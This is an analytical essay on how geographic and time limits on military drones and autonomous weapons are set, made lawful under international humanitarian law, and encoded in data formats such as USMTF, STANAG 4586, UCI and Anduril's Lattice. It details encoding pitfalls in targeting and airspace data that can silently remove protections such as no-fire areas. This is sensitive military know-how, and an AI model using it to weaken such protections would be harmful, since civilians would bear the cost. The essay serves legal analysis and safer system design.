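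On 13 January 2025, DJI began to stop blocking most of its consumer and enterprise drones in the United States from flying in restricted zones. Its apps would instead display data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air regulator, and its former Restricted Zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones", where pilots receive an alert and decide for themselves whether to fly (DJI, 2025). The affected zones included airports, power plants and the White House, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*.

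DJI said it made the change because drone rules and public awareness had matured since 2013, regulators hold the operator ultimately responsible, and Remote ID, which makes drones broadcast their identity, had made enforcement easier. It had already made the change in Britain and several EU countries during 2024. The law still requires American pilots to get FAA authorisation before they fly in these zones, and DJI still tells them to, but the company no longer enforces the requirement.

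PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025) pointed out that DJI made the change while drones were interfering with efforts to fight the Los Angeles wildfires and the company faced a possible American ban. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) objected that pilots can bypass the warning, and cited an unauthorised DJI drone that had just hit a firefighting aircraft. Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* warned that hundreds of sensitive sites might have to install counter-drone equipment. A warning only works on pilots who are willing to heed it, but the collision happened a few days before the change, so it can't show what the change did, and the old system had not prevented it.

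DJI's limit is only loosely comparable to military measures. A DJI pilot can now override it alone, whereas a gunner needs someone else's agreement and a danger-close attack requires the commander's initials.

### The reply from supporters of hard limits

Supporters of enforced boundaries answer that a boundary soon stops being a limit if waivers are easy to get. They could cite the Third Infantry Division's complaint that in 2003 V Corps continually attacked targets in the division's zone, short of the coordination line, without asking for the kill boxes to be opened and often without checking for the division's own aircraft. The corps staff were trained and knew the procedure. The controller with sixty drones could clear the queue by spending ten seconds on each request, but that would leave little time to check any of them.

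Their other answer concerns a vehicle that has lost its link and cannot ask for permission. The old doctrinal exception for forces unable to coordinate was meant for exceptional circumstances, but jamming is routine for drones. If losing contact released a drone from its boundary, an enemy could lift the boundary by jamming. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons avoids this by letting only people extend a weapon's limits.

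If a vehicle will be out of contact, a commander can issue the permission before launch, for example by letting it go two kilometres past a line until half past two. Encoding that permission as data is a separate difficulty, as is deciding which rule yields when two conflict. But a permission stored on board, with its own limits and expiry time, is in effect a larger boundary, which supporters of hard boundaries already accept. The two sides therefore nearly agree about vehicles out of contact. They disagree about vehicles that still have a link, where a waiver that takes two hours would come too late, but a commander might grant one without thinking if it took only a single tap.

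## The case that maps and lists cannot discharge the legal duties

Supporters of hard boundaries and supporters of waivable ones disagree about who may move a line and when, but many lawyers think neither position settles whether an attack is lawful. A drone can stay inside its engagement area, keep out of every no-fire area and attack nothing on the no-strike list, and the officer who launched it may still have broken the law. The lawyers disagree about what else the officer must do, when, and how much of it a machine can do on the officer's behalf.

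### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it. But *Out of the Loop*, a 2013 article by Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College, says that most of the treaty's rules on attacks reflect customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed.

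Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank meets the first condition by its nature, while a hotel meets it by its use when troops are staying there. Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, such as firing without aiming at a specific military objective.

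Proportionality, also in Article 51, prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The comparison is between expected harm and expected advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths and causes fifteen. The attack does not break this rule if five was not excessive. The advantage also changes during a war, so destroying the same command post might justify five expected deaths early on but not when the enemy is close to defeat.

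Article 57 turns these principles into precautions that an attacker must take. Maps and lists help with most of them but complete none.

| Precaution | What a map or list can supply | What someone still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that the target is a military objective | The locations of known protected objects | What this object is and how people are using it now |
| Choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm | Limits on weapons in a given area | Whether another weapon would do the job with less harm |
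| Refrain if the expected harm is excessive | A distance from known buildings | Who is near the target, and what the attack is worth today |
| Cancel or suspend if the facts turn out differently | An expiry time | Whether the facts have changed |
| Warn civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | The places to warn | Whether a warning is possible |
| Pick the least dangerous of several equivalent targets | The candidates | Which attack would endanger civilians least |

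Most of these duties require only what is feasible, meaning practically possible in light of humanitarian and military considerations. The states that drafted the protocol rejected an absolute duty to ensure that every target was a military objective. A crew that checked everything it could and still misidentified a target has not necessarily broken the rule.

The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, recounts that Switzerland and Austria argued at the drafting conference that this could realistically mean only senior commanders. He reports that the broader reading has since prevailed. The British military manual extends the responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative.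 The test is whether the person has any discretion over how to carry out the attack. An officer who approves a hundred machine-proposed engagement boxes in bulk therefore probably bears the duty for each of them, because the officer could have refused any one.

### List entries and zones as evidence

Article 57 requires attackers to verify that their targets "are neither civilians nor civilian objects and are not subject to special protection". It does not mention lists, so an unreported hospital that opened in a basement last week has the same protection as one that intelligence staff listed years ago. The missing entry may help explain why a crew attacked the hospital, and may even excuse the crew if nobody could feasibly have known, but it does not make the hospital a lawful target.

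A site can also lose its protection while it is still on the list. If soldiers put a machine gun in a church tower, the church may become a military objective for as long as they use it that way. Hospitals lose protection less easily. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, someone must be using the hospital to commit acts harmful to the enemy, and the attacker must normally give a warning first and allow time to comply.

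Software that never attacks a listed object is stricter than the law, which a commander may reasonably want, but software that treats every unlisted object as open to attack is looser than the law. The second error is much more serious because it may destroy a hospital, whereas the first spares a machine gun at a listed site.

Sari also cites Danish and Norwegian military manuals under which putting a person or object on a list of approved targets does not discharge the duty to verify. Staff need current intelligence and have to keep reassessing the entry until the attack. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation has moved elsewhere.

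Judges have also rejected an attempt to establish lawfulness by zone. In 2009 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled on the case of Dragomir Milošević, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. By Sari's summary, the court could not rely on the character of the zones under attack and had to look at the status of the people targeted in specific incidents. The case involved shelling and sniping rather than software, but a commander whose only defence was that the target was inside the kill box would probably meet the same objection.

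### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation from which the Geneva Conventions originated, applied this reasoning in detail to autonomous weapons in its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*.

The ICRC holds that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful, because the rules call for judgement in a particular context, though machines may carry out technical tasks. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular strike, so the ICRC concludes that the user must make the legal judgement before activating the weapon. That judgement must cover every strike that could follow, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC accordingly treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation.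 It finds support in a 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

Nobody can assess every possible strike in advance unless there are few of them, which is why the ICRC wants boundaries. It recommends a treaty that would restrict autonomous weapons through a combination of:

- targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships
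- limits on the area and duration of use
- limits on scale, including the number of engagements
- use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- supervision by a person who can intervene and deactivate the weapon, as far as feasible, and a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism otherwise.

It would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon altogether, those whose effects the user cannot adequately predict and those that target people.

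The larger the area and the longer the mission, the more likely a building's status is to change after launch. Suppose, for illustration, that an area contains 50 buildings, and each has a 1 in 500 chance per hour of changing status because troops move in or out. The chance that at least one changes is about 5 per cent over half an hour and about 45 per cent over six hours. Doubling the area would roughly double the number of buildings and so raise both chances. A judgement that was sound at launch can therefore be wrong hours later, even though the weapon has stayed where the commander wanted it.

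The ICRC wants the engagement box but does not regard it as enough. Because Article 57 requires attackers to cancel an attack if the facts turn out differently than expected, the ICRC says that neither instructions given beforehand nor technical features such as self-deactivation can be sufficient precautions by themselves. A geofence would presumably count as such a feature. The ICRC adds that the law may require a commander to choose a different weapon if using it is feasible and would let a person intervene and so reduce civilian harm.

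The main precedent for this case is landmines. The ICRC considers a mine that explodes on contact to be a rudimentary autonomous weapon. The 1996 protocol on mines required armed forces to take measures such as fencing and monitoring minefields and limiting how long mines stayed live. A year later, most states decided that such measures were not enough for mines triggered by people and banned those mines, but the ban did not cover anti-vehicle mines. This history is a fair warning about relying on limits of area and time, though a mine can stay live for years and a drone usually runs out of fuel or battery within hours.

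Many of the limits on the ICRC's list are proposals for new law. The organisation argues that they follow from existing rules but acknowledges that states disagree about what those rules require. The condition that no civilian objects be present would also rule out use in most towns and on many roads. The ICRC answers that armed forces already use most autonomous weapons where civilians are absent, and that a person supervises almost all of them in real time.

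### Judging lawfulness at launch

Schmitt and Thurnher were replying to Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that had called in 2012 for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because it argued that no robot could weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The two lawyers largely accept that machines won't do this well for the foreseeable future, but argue that machines don't need to, because people can make the judgement earlier.

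In outline, their method has a person decide before launch how much expected civilian harm would be acceptable for each type of target, and someone programs that figure into the weapon. In their example, a value of one civilian for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable during intense fighting. If the weapon estimates that a strike would exceed the limit, it breaks off or asks an operator. The limit has to be very conservative or adjustable. An operator could change it by radio, and a later system might raise it when it detected a concentration of tanks instead of a single one.

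Schmitt and Thurnher call these settings "shut-down criteria" and compare them to rules of engagement, which are often stricter than the law. People still make the legal judgement, and its "decisive juncture" is when the commander orders the weapon into battle. By then the commander must understand the weapon's range and blast radius, the values others have programmed into it, and the place where it will operate. A court would ask whether the decision to use it there was reasonable.

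If a reconnaissance drone could feasibly narrow down the enemy's location before an autonomous attack, the commander has to use it. Using an autonomous weapon is unlawful if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm without reducing the chance of success or endangering its operator. Schmitt and Thurnher also warn that the decision to use an autonomous weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a person last programmed it, because the movements of local civilians change. They note that where jamming is common, the launch will probably be the commander's last chance to exercise judgement.

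Schmitt and Thurnher reach a different conclusion from the ICRC, but both expect people to make the decisive legal judgement no later than launch, and both have reasons to keep the mission short. They differ in that the ICRC requires the user to make sure that any possible strike will be lawful, while Schmitt and Thurnher ask for a reasonable decision and tolerate some error. For example, when a weapon hunts enemy troop carriers along a road that civilian lorries also use, the ICRC considers the attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect a lorry to trigger a strike. Schmitt and Thurnher would ask how likely that was, what the alternatives were and whether a reasonable attacker would have gone ahead.

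Some parts of their case have held up better than others. They wrote in 2013 that no fully autonomous weapons had "even left the drawing board", and much of the technology they describe, such as software that adjusts its own limits, was hypothetical. Their legal argument doesn't depend on that technology, since a commander with cruder weapons would have to use them in fewer places.

### Verifying the particular target

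Sari disagrees with the ICRC too, but does not think a commander can meet all the duties at launch. The duty to verify applies to the specific object the weapon is about to hit. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. At launch nobody has selected a specific object yet, so nobody can finish verifying it.

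Sari divides verification into four tasks, which are gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the earlier work was about. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over an area looking for air-defence radars, shows how people and a machine can share them:

1. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, build a library of their signals and set how close a match must be.
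2. The Harpy flies to its assigned area and listens for radar emissions.
3. It compares each signal with the library.
4. If the match is good enough, it dives on the radar. If the radar switches off first, it breaks off the attack.

People have done the legal classification in advance, but the Harpy gathers some of the information, checks it and selects the particular radar. The emission shows that an emitter is hostile, and the assigned area plays no part in this. The emission is also what makes the object a target, so little can go wrong between detecting it and identifying a target.

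Sari then considers a more ambitious weapon, modelled on the Israeli SPICE-250 bomb, that would search an area for several types of vehicle and choose among them. It would recognise them by learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant facts, so how well it verified a target would depend on how closely those features matched the facts.

Sari objects to the ICRC's premise that only people may verify targets. Because people cannot do so until the weapon has found a target, the premise would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. The ICRC doesn't accept that conclusion, so Sari argues that it has to give up the premise. Article 57 specifies who bears the duty to verify, but it doesn't forbid them to use a machine to carry it out.

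The ICRC could answer that a commander can, in effect, verify targets beforehand. If the commander has established that only enemy warships match the target profile in a stretch of open sea, whatever triggers the weapon there will be a lawful target. This works well for empty sea or desert and badly for a road with mixed traffic. On the text of Article 57, Sari seems to have the better argument, but the two positions differ little in practice wherever only lawful targets inside the boundary could trigger the weapon.

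Sari does not give commanders a free hand. If people could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, they generally have to take part. Handing over the whole task is lawful only if the machine can verify targets well enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian cost. Sari also holds that the proportionality rule comes into play only once the weapon has selected a target, which leaves three ways to apply it:

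- The weapon can send what it sees to a person who decides, which is slow and impossible when the link is down.
- The machine can make the assessment, which current systems cannot do reliably.
- The designers can make the weapon disengage whenever it detects a risk to civilians.

For a vehicle out of contact, the last of these is probably the only realistic choice. It is also a hard constraint, but it depends on what the sensors detect rather than on a map. Sari warns that it would severely limit the weapon's usefulness, and that avoiding all damage to civilian objects would be harder than avoiding harm to people.

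Engineers would also have to turn legal doubt into a number, and states have not agreed on one. Norway's manual allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty, and Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the danger of getting it wrong. A programmer who sets one confidence level for every mission has therefore made a legal choice that the commander needs to know about.

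### The UN negotiations

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and mines. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) had until the end of 2026 to draft, by consensus, elements of a possible agreement.

The December 2025 draft of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* contains a version of the engagement box. Under it, states should ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". The provision is soft, since it uses "should" and sets no maximum for any of the four. The draft presents the limits as one means of ensuring human judgement and control, alongside a responsible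 chain of command in which a person assesses the legal obligations. That is close to the ICRC's view that boundaries are necessary but insufficient.

By June 2026 the chair had moved these measures into a new paragraph 12. Sari reports that this version calls for human judgement and control but adds that they need not be constant or direct. Sari objects that it doesn't specify which tasks a machine may take over. The phrase "assessment of legal obligations by a human" could mean that a person must answer for the assessment, or that a person must carry out every part of it. Sari and the ICRC disagree on this point.

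The draft already had broad support. In November 2025 a group of states told the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025) that the text was a sufficient basis for the experts to fulfil their mandate. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from it, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty. The 128 parties agreed on a text on 5 September, but the expert group had not yet published it when The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) appeared the next day.

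When the parties met in Geneva to decide what to do with it, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. On 21 November the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing itself to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Because the parties decide by consensus, any one of them can block a geographic or time limit, or weaken it until it restricts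 very little.

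## Whether a control measure keeps its meaning when written for a machine

A vehicle can apply the limits on area and time that states or commanders set only as data. A staff officer writes a control measure for other officers, who fill the gaps from training and can call headquarters when the wording is unclear. Software has only the values that someone entered, and it must produce an answer for every position and every second. A measure can change meaning when it is encoded, even without a typing mistake, usually because the data format has a place for the boundary but none for the conditions attached to it.

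### A no-fire area as data

Suppose a brigade is approaching a town with a hospital. Its staff issue a no-fire area covering everything within 400 metres of the building, from six in the morning on 3 May until six in the evening on 5 May. To apply that order, an armed drone needs at least these entries:

| Field | Entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Type code | NFA, for no-fire area | The software has a shape but no rule to go with it |
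| Shape and map datum | A 400-metre circle around a stated point, on a stated datum (the model of the Earth behind the coordinates) | The circle can land 100 metres or more from where the staff drew it |
| Altitude band | From the ground up, with no ceiling | One program applies the area at every height and another at none |
| Active times | 0600 on 3 May to 1800 on 5 May, in a stated time zone | The area starts or ends hours off, or never ends |
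| Issuing authority | Headquarters, 2nd Brigade | The drone must reject every approval or accept one from anybody |
| Exceptions | Missions that the brigade approves one by one; immediate protection of troops under attack from inside the area | The drone enforces an absolute ban that the brigade did not order |
| Version | 3, replacing 2 | The drone may hold two circles around the hospital and no way to choose between them |

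Engineers handle a control measure's shape best, but ordinary mistakes can still change it. According to the U.S. Army's *Airspace Control* (2013), soldiers generally write positions in degrees, minutes and seconds, while the airspace control order uses degrees and decimal minutes. A latitude of 40°21′12″ in an army order becomes 40°21.2′ in the airspace order, because 12 seconds is a fifth of a minute. A clerk who copies the digits as 40°21.12′ moves the point about 150 metres south, which shrinks the buffer on the hospital's north side from 400 metres to 250.

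Grid squares can cause bigger errors. The Pentagon's worldwide grid and an older type that individual theatres set up both use cells about 30 nautical miles across and divide them into "keypads". A keypad is about 5 nautical miles across in the worldwide grid and about 10 in the older one, so an instruction to open one keypad could open four times the intended area if it is written for the worldwide grid but read on the older one.

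Heights cause more trouble because they can be measured from several different reference surfaces. The U.S. Army noted in 2013 that the standard message format for airspace measures had no option for height above the ellipsoid, the smooth mathematical surface that GPS uses, so staff had to enter height above mean sea level. The two heights can differ by hundreds of feet, and GPS-guided munitions generally use height above the ellipsoid.

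Some newer software has the opposite convention. In *Entity*, the published data model for the American defence company Anduril's Lattice software, the corners of a zone can have a height above the ellipsoid, so someone has to convert any ceiling given in metres above sea level. A corner with no altitude counts as being on the ground, and the height of the shape above it is optional. If the staff leave both blank, the zone has no thickness. A program that tests position in three dimensions would never register a flying drone as inside it, while a program that ignores height would count a drone over the zone as inside at any altitude.

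The type code matters most because it determines which of the vehicle's actions the software checks. A no-fire area limits where weapons and their effects may go, so a drone may still fly over a hospital inside it to observe. If the drone's software offers only a keep-out zone and the staff use that instead, the drone can no longer fly over the hospital, but the software doesn't stop it from releasing a weapon outside the zone that lands inside. The zone would still look correct on the operator's screen.

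Even the issuing authority is sometimes unclear. The Army's 2013 manual allows a unit of any size to establish a no-fire area, but the next column of the same table lists the airspace control authority as the establishing body. The second entry may reflect who publishes the measure. An officer would probably work that out, but a programmer filling in an "authority" field has to choose one of the two entries.

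### Approvals and exceptions as a rule

For a restrictive measure, let *E* be the area that the effects of a planned strike may reach, *Z* the zone, *T* the period when the zone is active, and *H* the headquarters named in the order. The measure permits the strike at time *t* if

*E* lies outside *Z*, **or** *t* lies outside *T*, **or** *H* has approved this strike for time *t*.

Onboard software can check the area and the time from stored data, but the approval has to come from outside, in a message that identifies the strike, the period and the sender. An on-off switch for the whole area is not equivalent. If the brigade approves one artillery mission into the area and its staff switch the area off to allow it, every other weapon in range is also allowed to fire around the hospital until they switch it back on.

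The exception for immediate protection adds another alternative condition to the rule, and whether it is met depends on the judgement of the commander under attack. Designers can give that commander a way to send the judgement, or they can omit the condition and accept a rule stricter than doctrine.

Permissive measures need a different form. An open kill box satisfies one requirement, coordination with the land commander:

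coordination is complete if the target lies inside an open kill box, **or** the land commander has agreed to the strike.

A strike inside a kill box still has to pass every other rule. If a programmer writes "attack if inside the kill box", a measure that saves a radio call becomes permission to attack. Anduril describes its engagement zones in rather similar terms, saying they "allow for engaging an entity if it comes within the zone" of another. That is one line of developer documentation, and the system probably has other checks. But the Army's engagement area, despite the similar name, gives no such permission.

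Exceptions can be lost even earlier, in the definitions that programmers work from. *JP3-52 Joint Airspace Control Codes*, a public list of codes for airspace measures, defines a no-fire area as one into which fires or their effects are prohibited, and lists no exceptions. The 2013 Army manual gives the same definition but adds both exceptions. The code list does keep the exception for a no-fly area, because the joint definition includes the words "except as authorized". A programmer who worked only from the list would therefore allow waivers for no-fly areas but not for no-fire areas, although doctrine allows exceptions to both.

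### The kill box that had no code

The kill box is the best-documented case of a control measure that its own software could not express. No one noticed the problem for about 15 years, according to *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022), an account for the Air Land Sea Application Center (ALSA), which writes the shared manual.

The term "kill box" had already changed meaning more than once. Planners in South Korea and West Germany drew the first kill boxes in the late 1970s to coordinate attacks by aircraft and artillery. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners had labelled every square of a theatre-wide grid a kill box, and controllers used the labels for both navigation and attacks. According to *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008), an "open" box at that time meant that land forces would not fire artillery into it above an agreed altitude. After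 the invasion, officers recommended sending aircraft to a kill box only when the aircraft were supposed to attack something there. The first shared manual, published in 2005, made the kill box a fire support measure and introduced the blue and purple types, so that "open" came to involve permission to attack without further coordination.

That manual assumed that the software would be updated to match. In 2005 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which maintains the US Message Text Format, the standard for American military orders sent as structured text, prepared the new measure for the format's 2006 edition. It changed an outdated code, KILLB, to KILLBX, since six characters was the safe limit. But the agency could not make anyone install the new edition. The Theater Battle Management Core System, which the Air Force used to produce its air tasking and airspace control orders, stayed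 on the 2004 edition, which reflected 2003 doctrine. In 2007 the Air Force decided to replace the system and stopped funding major upgrades to it. The replacement had still not reached the field in 2022.

The services kept revising the manual without testing it on the systems staffs used. As a result, staffs could not carry out many instructions in the 2014 and 2018 editions digitally, and the writers did not know it. Staffs used local workarounds inside the old format.

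In 2008 the writers' working group considered replacing the kill box with the joint fires area, a new measure that a joint test programme had spent several years developing. Neuenswander and colleagues report that the group declined, partly because the new measure depended on unreleased software that might not meet its users' needs. The group kept the kill box, though the order-writing system had no code for that either.

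In 2020 the Army and Air Force doctrine centres asked which type of restricted operations zone should represent the airspace half of a kill box. The choice mattered because artillery software would respond to it. While investigating, the reviewers found that KILLBX was not available in any airspace control order that the planning system produced.

ALSA then worked out how to build a kill box from what the 2004 edition did offer, though the exact construction is not public. In December 2021 it tested the result live on systems from all the services. The order went through, and the Army's artillery software responded correctly to each part of the box. The test also confirmed that staff at every level still had to track by hand whether a box was open or closed to fires and to aircraft.

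A drone that received such an order would have the box's outline and times, but no value for "open" in the rule above. A programmer could find precedent for defaulting to either open or closed, since V Corps and the Marines made opposite choices in 2003. Closed is safer, but it would leave the drone useless in a box that its commander had opened by radio. ALSA's list of tested systems includes planning software, artillery computers and a crewed radar aircraft, but no drone or drone control station.

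Fillman and DeFore note that a Joint Chiefs instruction to use the current edition had gone unheeded for 17 years, but also that the freeze had an unintended benefit. Because all the services had to exchange these orders in the 2004 edition, their systems had a common reference point while other software changed quickly. If the Air Force had upgraded alone, it might have sent codes that the other services' computers rejected. The two officers were writing in April 2022, and the Air Force may have fixed some of this since.

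### From 168 usages to 97

A format can also have too many codes. In 2010, working groups cut the list of usages from 168 to 97 for technical as well as doctrinal reasons. Roberts and colleagues argue that machines can exchange measures properly only when the services use the same terms in their data. The groups wanted every airspace and fires system to recognise the same five airspace measures: restricted operations zones, air corridors, coordination altitudes, no-fly areas and high-density airspace control zones, which are crowded blocks of airspace that a ground commander normally controls. They made the changes in stages so that software managers could keep up, and left some air and maritime defence measures for later.

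The codes have been slower to settle. The public code list has 109 usages in eight types, though it may follow older doctrine. It also includes notes on where the message format and the doctrine use different words. For example, staff have to enter a fighter engagement zone (airspace in which fighters normally deal with air threats) as a "land fighter engagement zone", because the message format does not include the usual name. An officer can learn this from the note, but a program that searches incoming orders for the usual name will find nothing and may treat the airspace as unrestricted.

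The coordinating altitude, where responsibility passes between controllers, is a more serious case. American doctrine distinguishes it from the coordination level, but the code list pairs the two terms as if they were interchangeable. The U.S. Army wrote in 2013 that digital systems could not implement the newly defined coordinating altitude because the definition gives a height without an area. Staff had to supply the area as text or use a unit's boundaries. Small drones fly mostly below that height, so an encoding error may send them to the wrong controller for permission.

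### What the formats can express

Uncrewed vehicles now receive their limits through several formats, which engineers designed for different jobs:

- The US Message Text Format carries the airspace control order. Its measures have fixed codes, and whatever the codes leave out goes into free text.
- Cursor on Target is a short, extensible message giving what, when and where. Operators of small drones can use it to put information on the shared map.
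- STANAG 4586 is NATO's standard for messages between a control station and an uncrewed aircraft. A module specific to each aircraft type translates them into commands for that aircraft.
- The Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI) is a set of messages for machines that carry out missions together. The U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) is version 2.5, released in January.
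- Lattice is commercial software that shows operators a shared picture and assigns tasks to vehicles. Anduril publishes a software kit so that other developers can connect to it.

Limits on place and time cause the fewest problems when their shape is fixed. Braszko and Marvel, analysts at the Center for Army Lessons Learned, give the example of a unit that requires its short-range drones to stay below 200 feet above the ground and within 500 metres of the platoon. A fixed polygon can't express that rule, because the circle moves with the platoon and the ceiling rises and falls with the terrain. The drone needs the platoon's position, a terrain map and a rule for what to do when the platoon stops reporting. Braszko and Marvel also note that battalions and smaller units usually receive only excerpts of the airspace control order, often because the order is classified, and that brigade staff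 turn it into guidance for them. The limit a drone operator enters may therefore already be a paraphrase of the order.

Approvals are much harder to express. Under STANAG 4586, a control station requests a level of control over an aircraft and receives a grant or a refusal. This exchange settles who may fly the aircraft or point its camera, but it does not record that a brigade has approved one strike into a no-fire area. Manufacturers can add such approvals as private messages outside the common set, and the U.S. Army (2026) maintains documents that describe the private messages used with its own drone standards. A control station whose developers lack the relevant document cannot read the approval, even if it otherwise complies with the standard.

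Cursor on Target has the same weakness in a milder form. *cot domain* describes the format's optional fields. In one of them, each system that handles a message is expected to add its own entry, and the list of entries is open-ended. Anyone can therefore add a field for approvals. But a receiving program usually ignores added fields it does not recognise, and a drone that ignores the approval field on a no-fire area will enforce an absolute ban.

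UCI is better suited to the task in principle, because it covers commands as well as information about the situation. But the Air Force lets each programme adopt only the messages it needs, so an approval can reach another aircraft only if both programmes chose the message that contains it. A briefing by the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center acknowledges that UCI "lacks a common implementation" and that programmes write extensions that then need translation. It lists the B-21 bomber, the F-35 fighter, the MQ-9 drone and the collaborative combat aircraft among the adopters.

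The number of translators needed to link programmes directly grows quickly with the number of programmes. If six programmes each have their own extensions, linking them all takes 6 × 5 = 30 one-way translators, any of which could drop an exception. Translating through a common core reduces the number to 12. The planned version 3.0 would have a core set of messages for every programme and put the rest into separate profiles. Whether that helps depends on whether the designers put conditions and approvals in the core or in the profiles, since a profile that a programme can skip is not much better than an extension.

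The public documentation for Anduril's Lattice shows what a modern format includes and leaves out. A control area can be a keep-in zone, a keep-out zone, a loiter zone or a ditch zone, where a vehicle dives into the ground when its assignment ends. The only airspace measure type among the published zone fields is a landing zone. The published format has no field for a condition, an exception or an approval, but it has a note of up to 150 characters for loose associations, such as a link to a particular artillery unit. "Missions approved by 2nd Brigade only" would fit in that note. A language model could probably turn it into something a vehicle can act on, but the exception would then depend on how the model interpreted a sentence, so it would not really be a hard constraint. Military customers may also have fields that Anduril does not publish.

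Lattice's notion of authority is technical. According to Anduril's *Publish entity*, whoever publishes a zone through the software owns it, and other sources may not edit or delete it. Some fields can still be overridden, including the expiry time, according to the data model. If two people override the same field at once, "the last writer wins", according to the reference manual for *lattice-sdk 0.1.2*, one of the published software kits. On a battlefield the issuing headquarters should win, even if a subordinate made the later change. Access controls outside these functions may prevent the conflict, and a force that uses Lattice for no-fire areas would need to check that they do.

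Automatic expiry is safer for some control measures than for others. According to Anduril's *Entities overview*, a zone in Lattice normally needs an expiry time less than 30 days away, and the software deletes the zone when that time passes. Developers can flag long-lived zones to persist, but even these do not come back after a service restart unless their source republished them within the previous five minutes. Losing a kill box this way is fairly safe because forces go back to asking permission, but losing a no-fire area removes protection from whatever it covered, such as a hospital. A designer therefore has to set the expiry default separately for each type of measure.

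Lattice offers a workable way to grant an approval. An operator can create a task, state on whose behalf it is issued, and attach a keep-in zone. A brigade could grant its exception as a new task with its own zone and time limit, which comes close to the permission issued before launch that both supporters and critics of hard boundaries can accept. If that zone overlaps a standing keep-out zone, the format alone does not settle which one the vehicle should follow.

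The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* is meant to let forces swap autonomy software between aircraft in hours instead of months, which makes consistency between programs more important. RTX Collins and Shield AI already supply such software for the collaborative combat aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. Two aircraft on one mission could therefore receive the same no-fire area and process it with different companies' software. Smith (2026), in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*, reports that the architecture also separates mission software from safety-critical flight systems. That separation suits the small, independent monitor that supporters of hard boundaries want, but if the mission software and the monitor each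 hold a copy of the zone, testers have to check both.

### Tests of whether the meaning survives

Testers need an answer key before they test any software. They could give a group of officers the written order for the hospital's no-fire area and a few dozen situations, and ask whether a strike would comply in each. If the officers disagree, the order is ambiguous and no encoding can preserve its meaning. Officers may disagree about terms that American and NATO doctrine define differently, so the group should include officers trained in each.

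The easiest test of the software is a round trip, in which staff export the measure from the planning system to the vehicle, export it back and compare every field. This catches shifted coordinates, dropped times and lost version numbers. It does not show that the vehicle acts on what it stores, since a 150-character note can come back intact without affecting the vehicle's behaviour.

Testers therefore also have to compare the vehicle's decisions with the answer key. The rule for the no-fire area has three conditions, each true or false, which makes eight combinations. It forbids the strike in only one, when the effects reach into the zone, the zone is active and nobody has approved the strike. A program that ignores the no-fire area gets seven out of eight right, and so does one that enforces the area but cannot process approvals. The first would fire at the surroundings of a hospital and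 the second would merely refuse an approved strike, so testers should count the two kinds of error separately.

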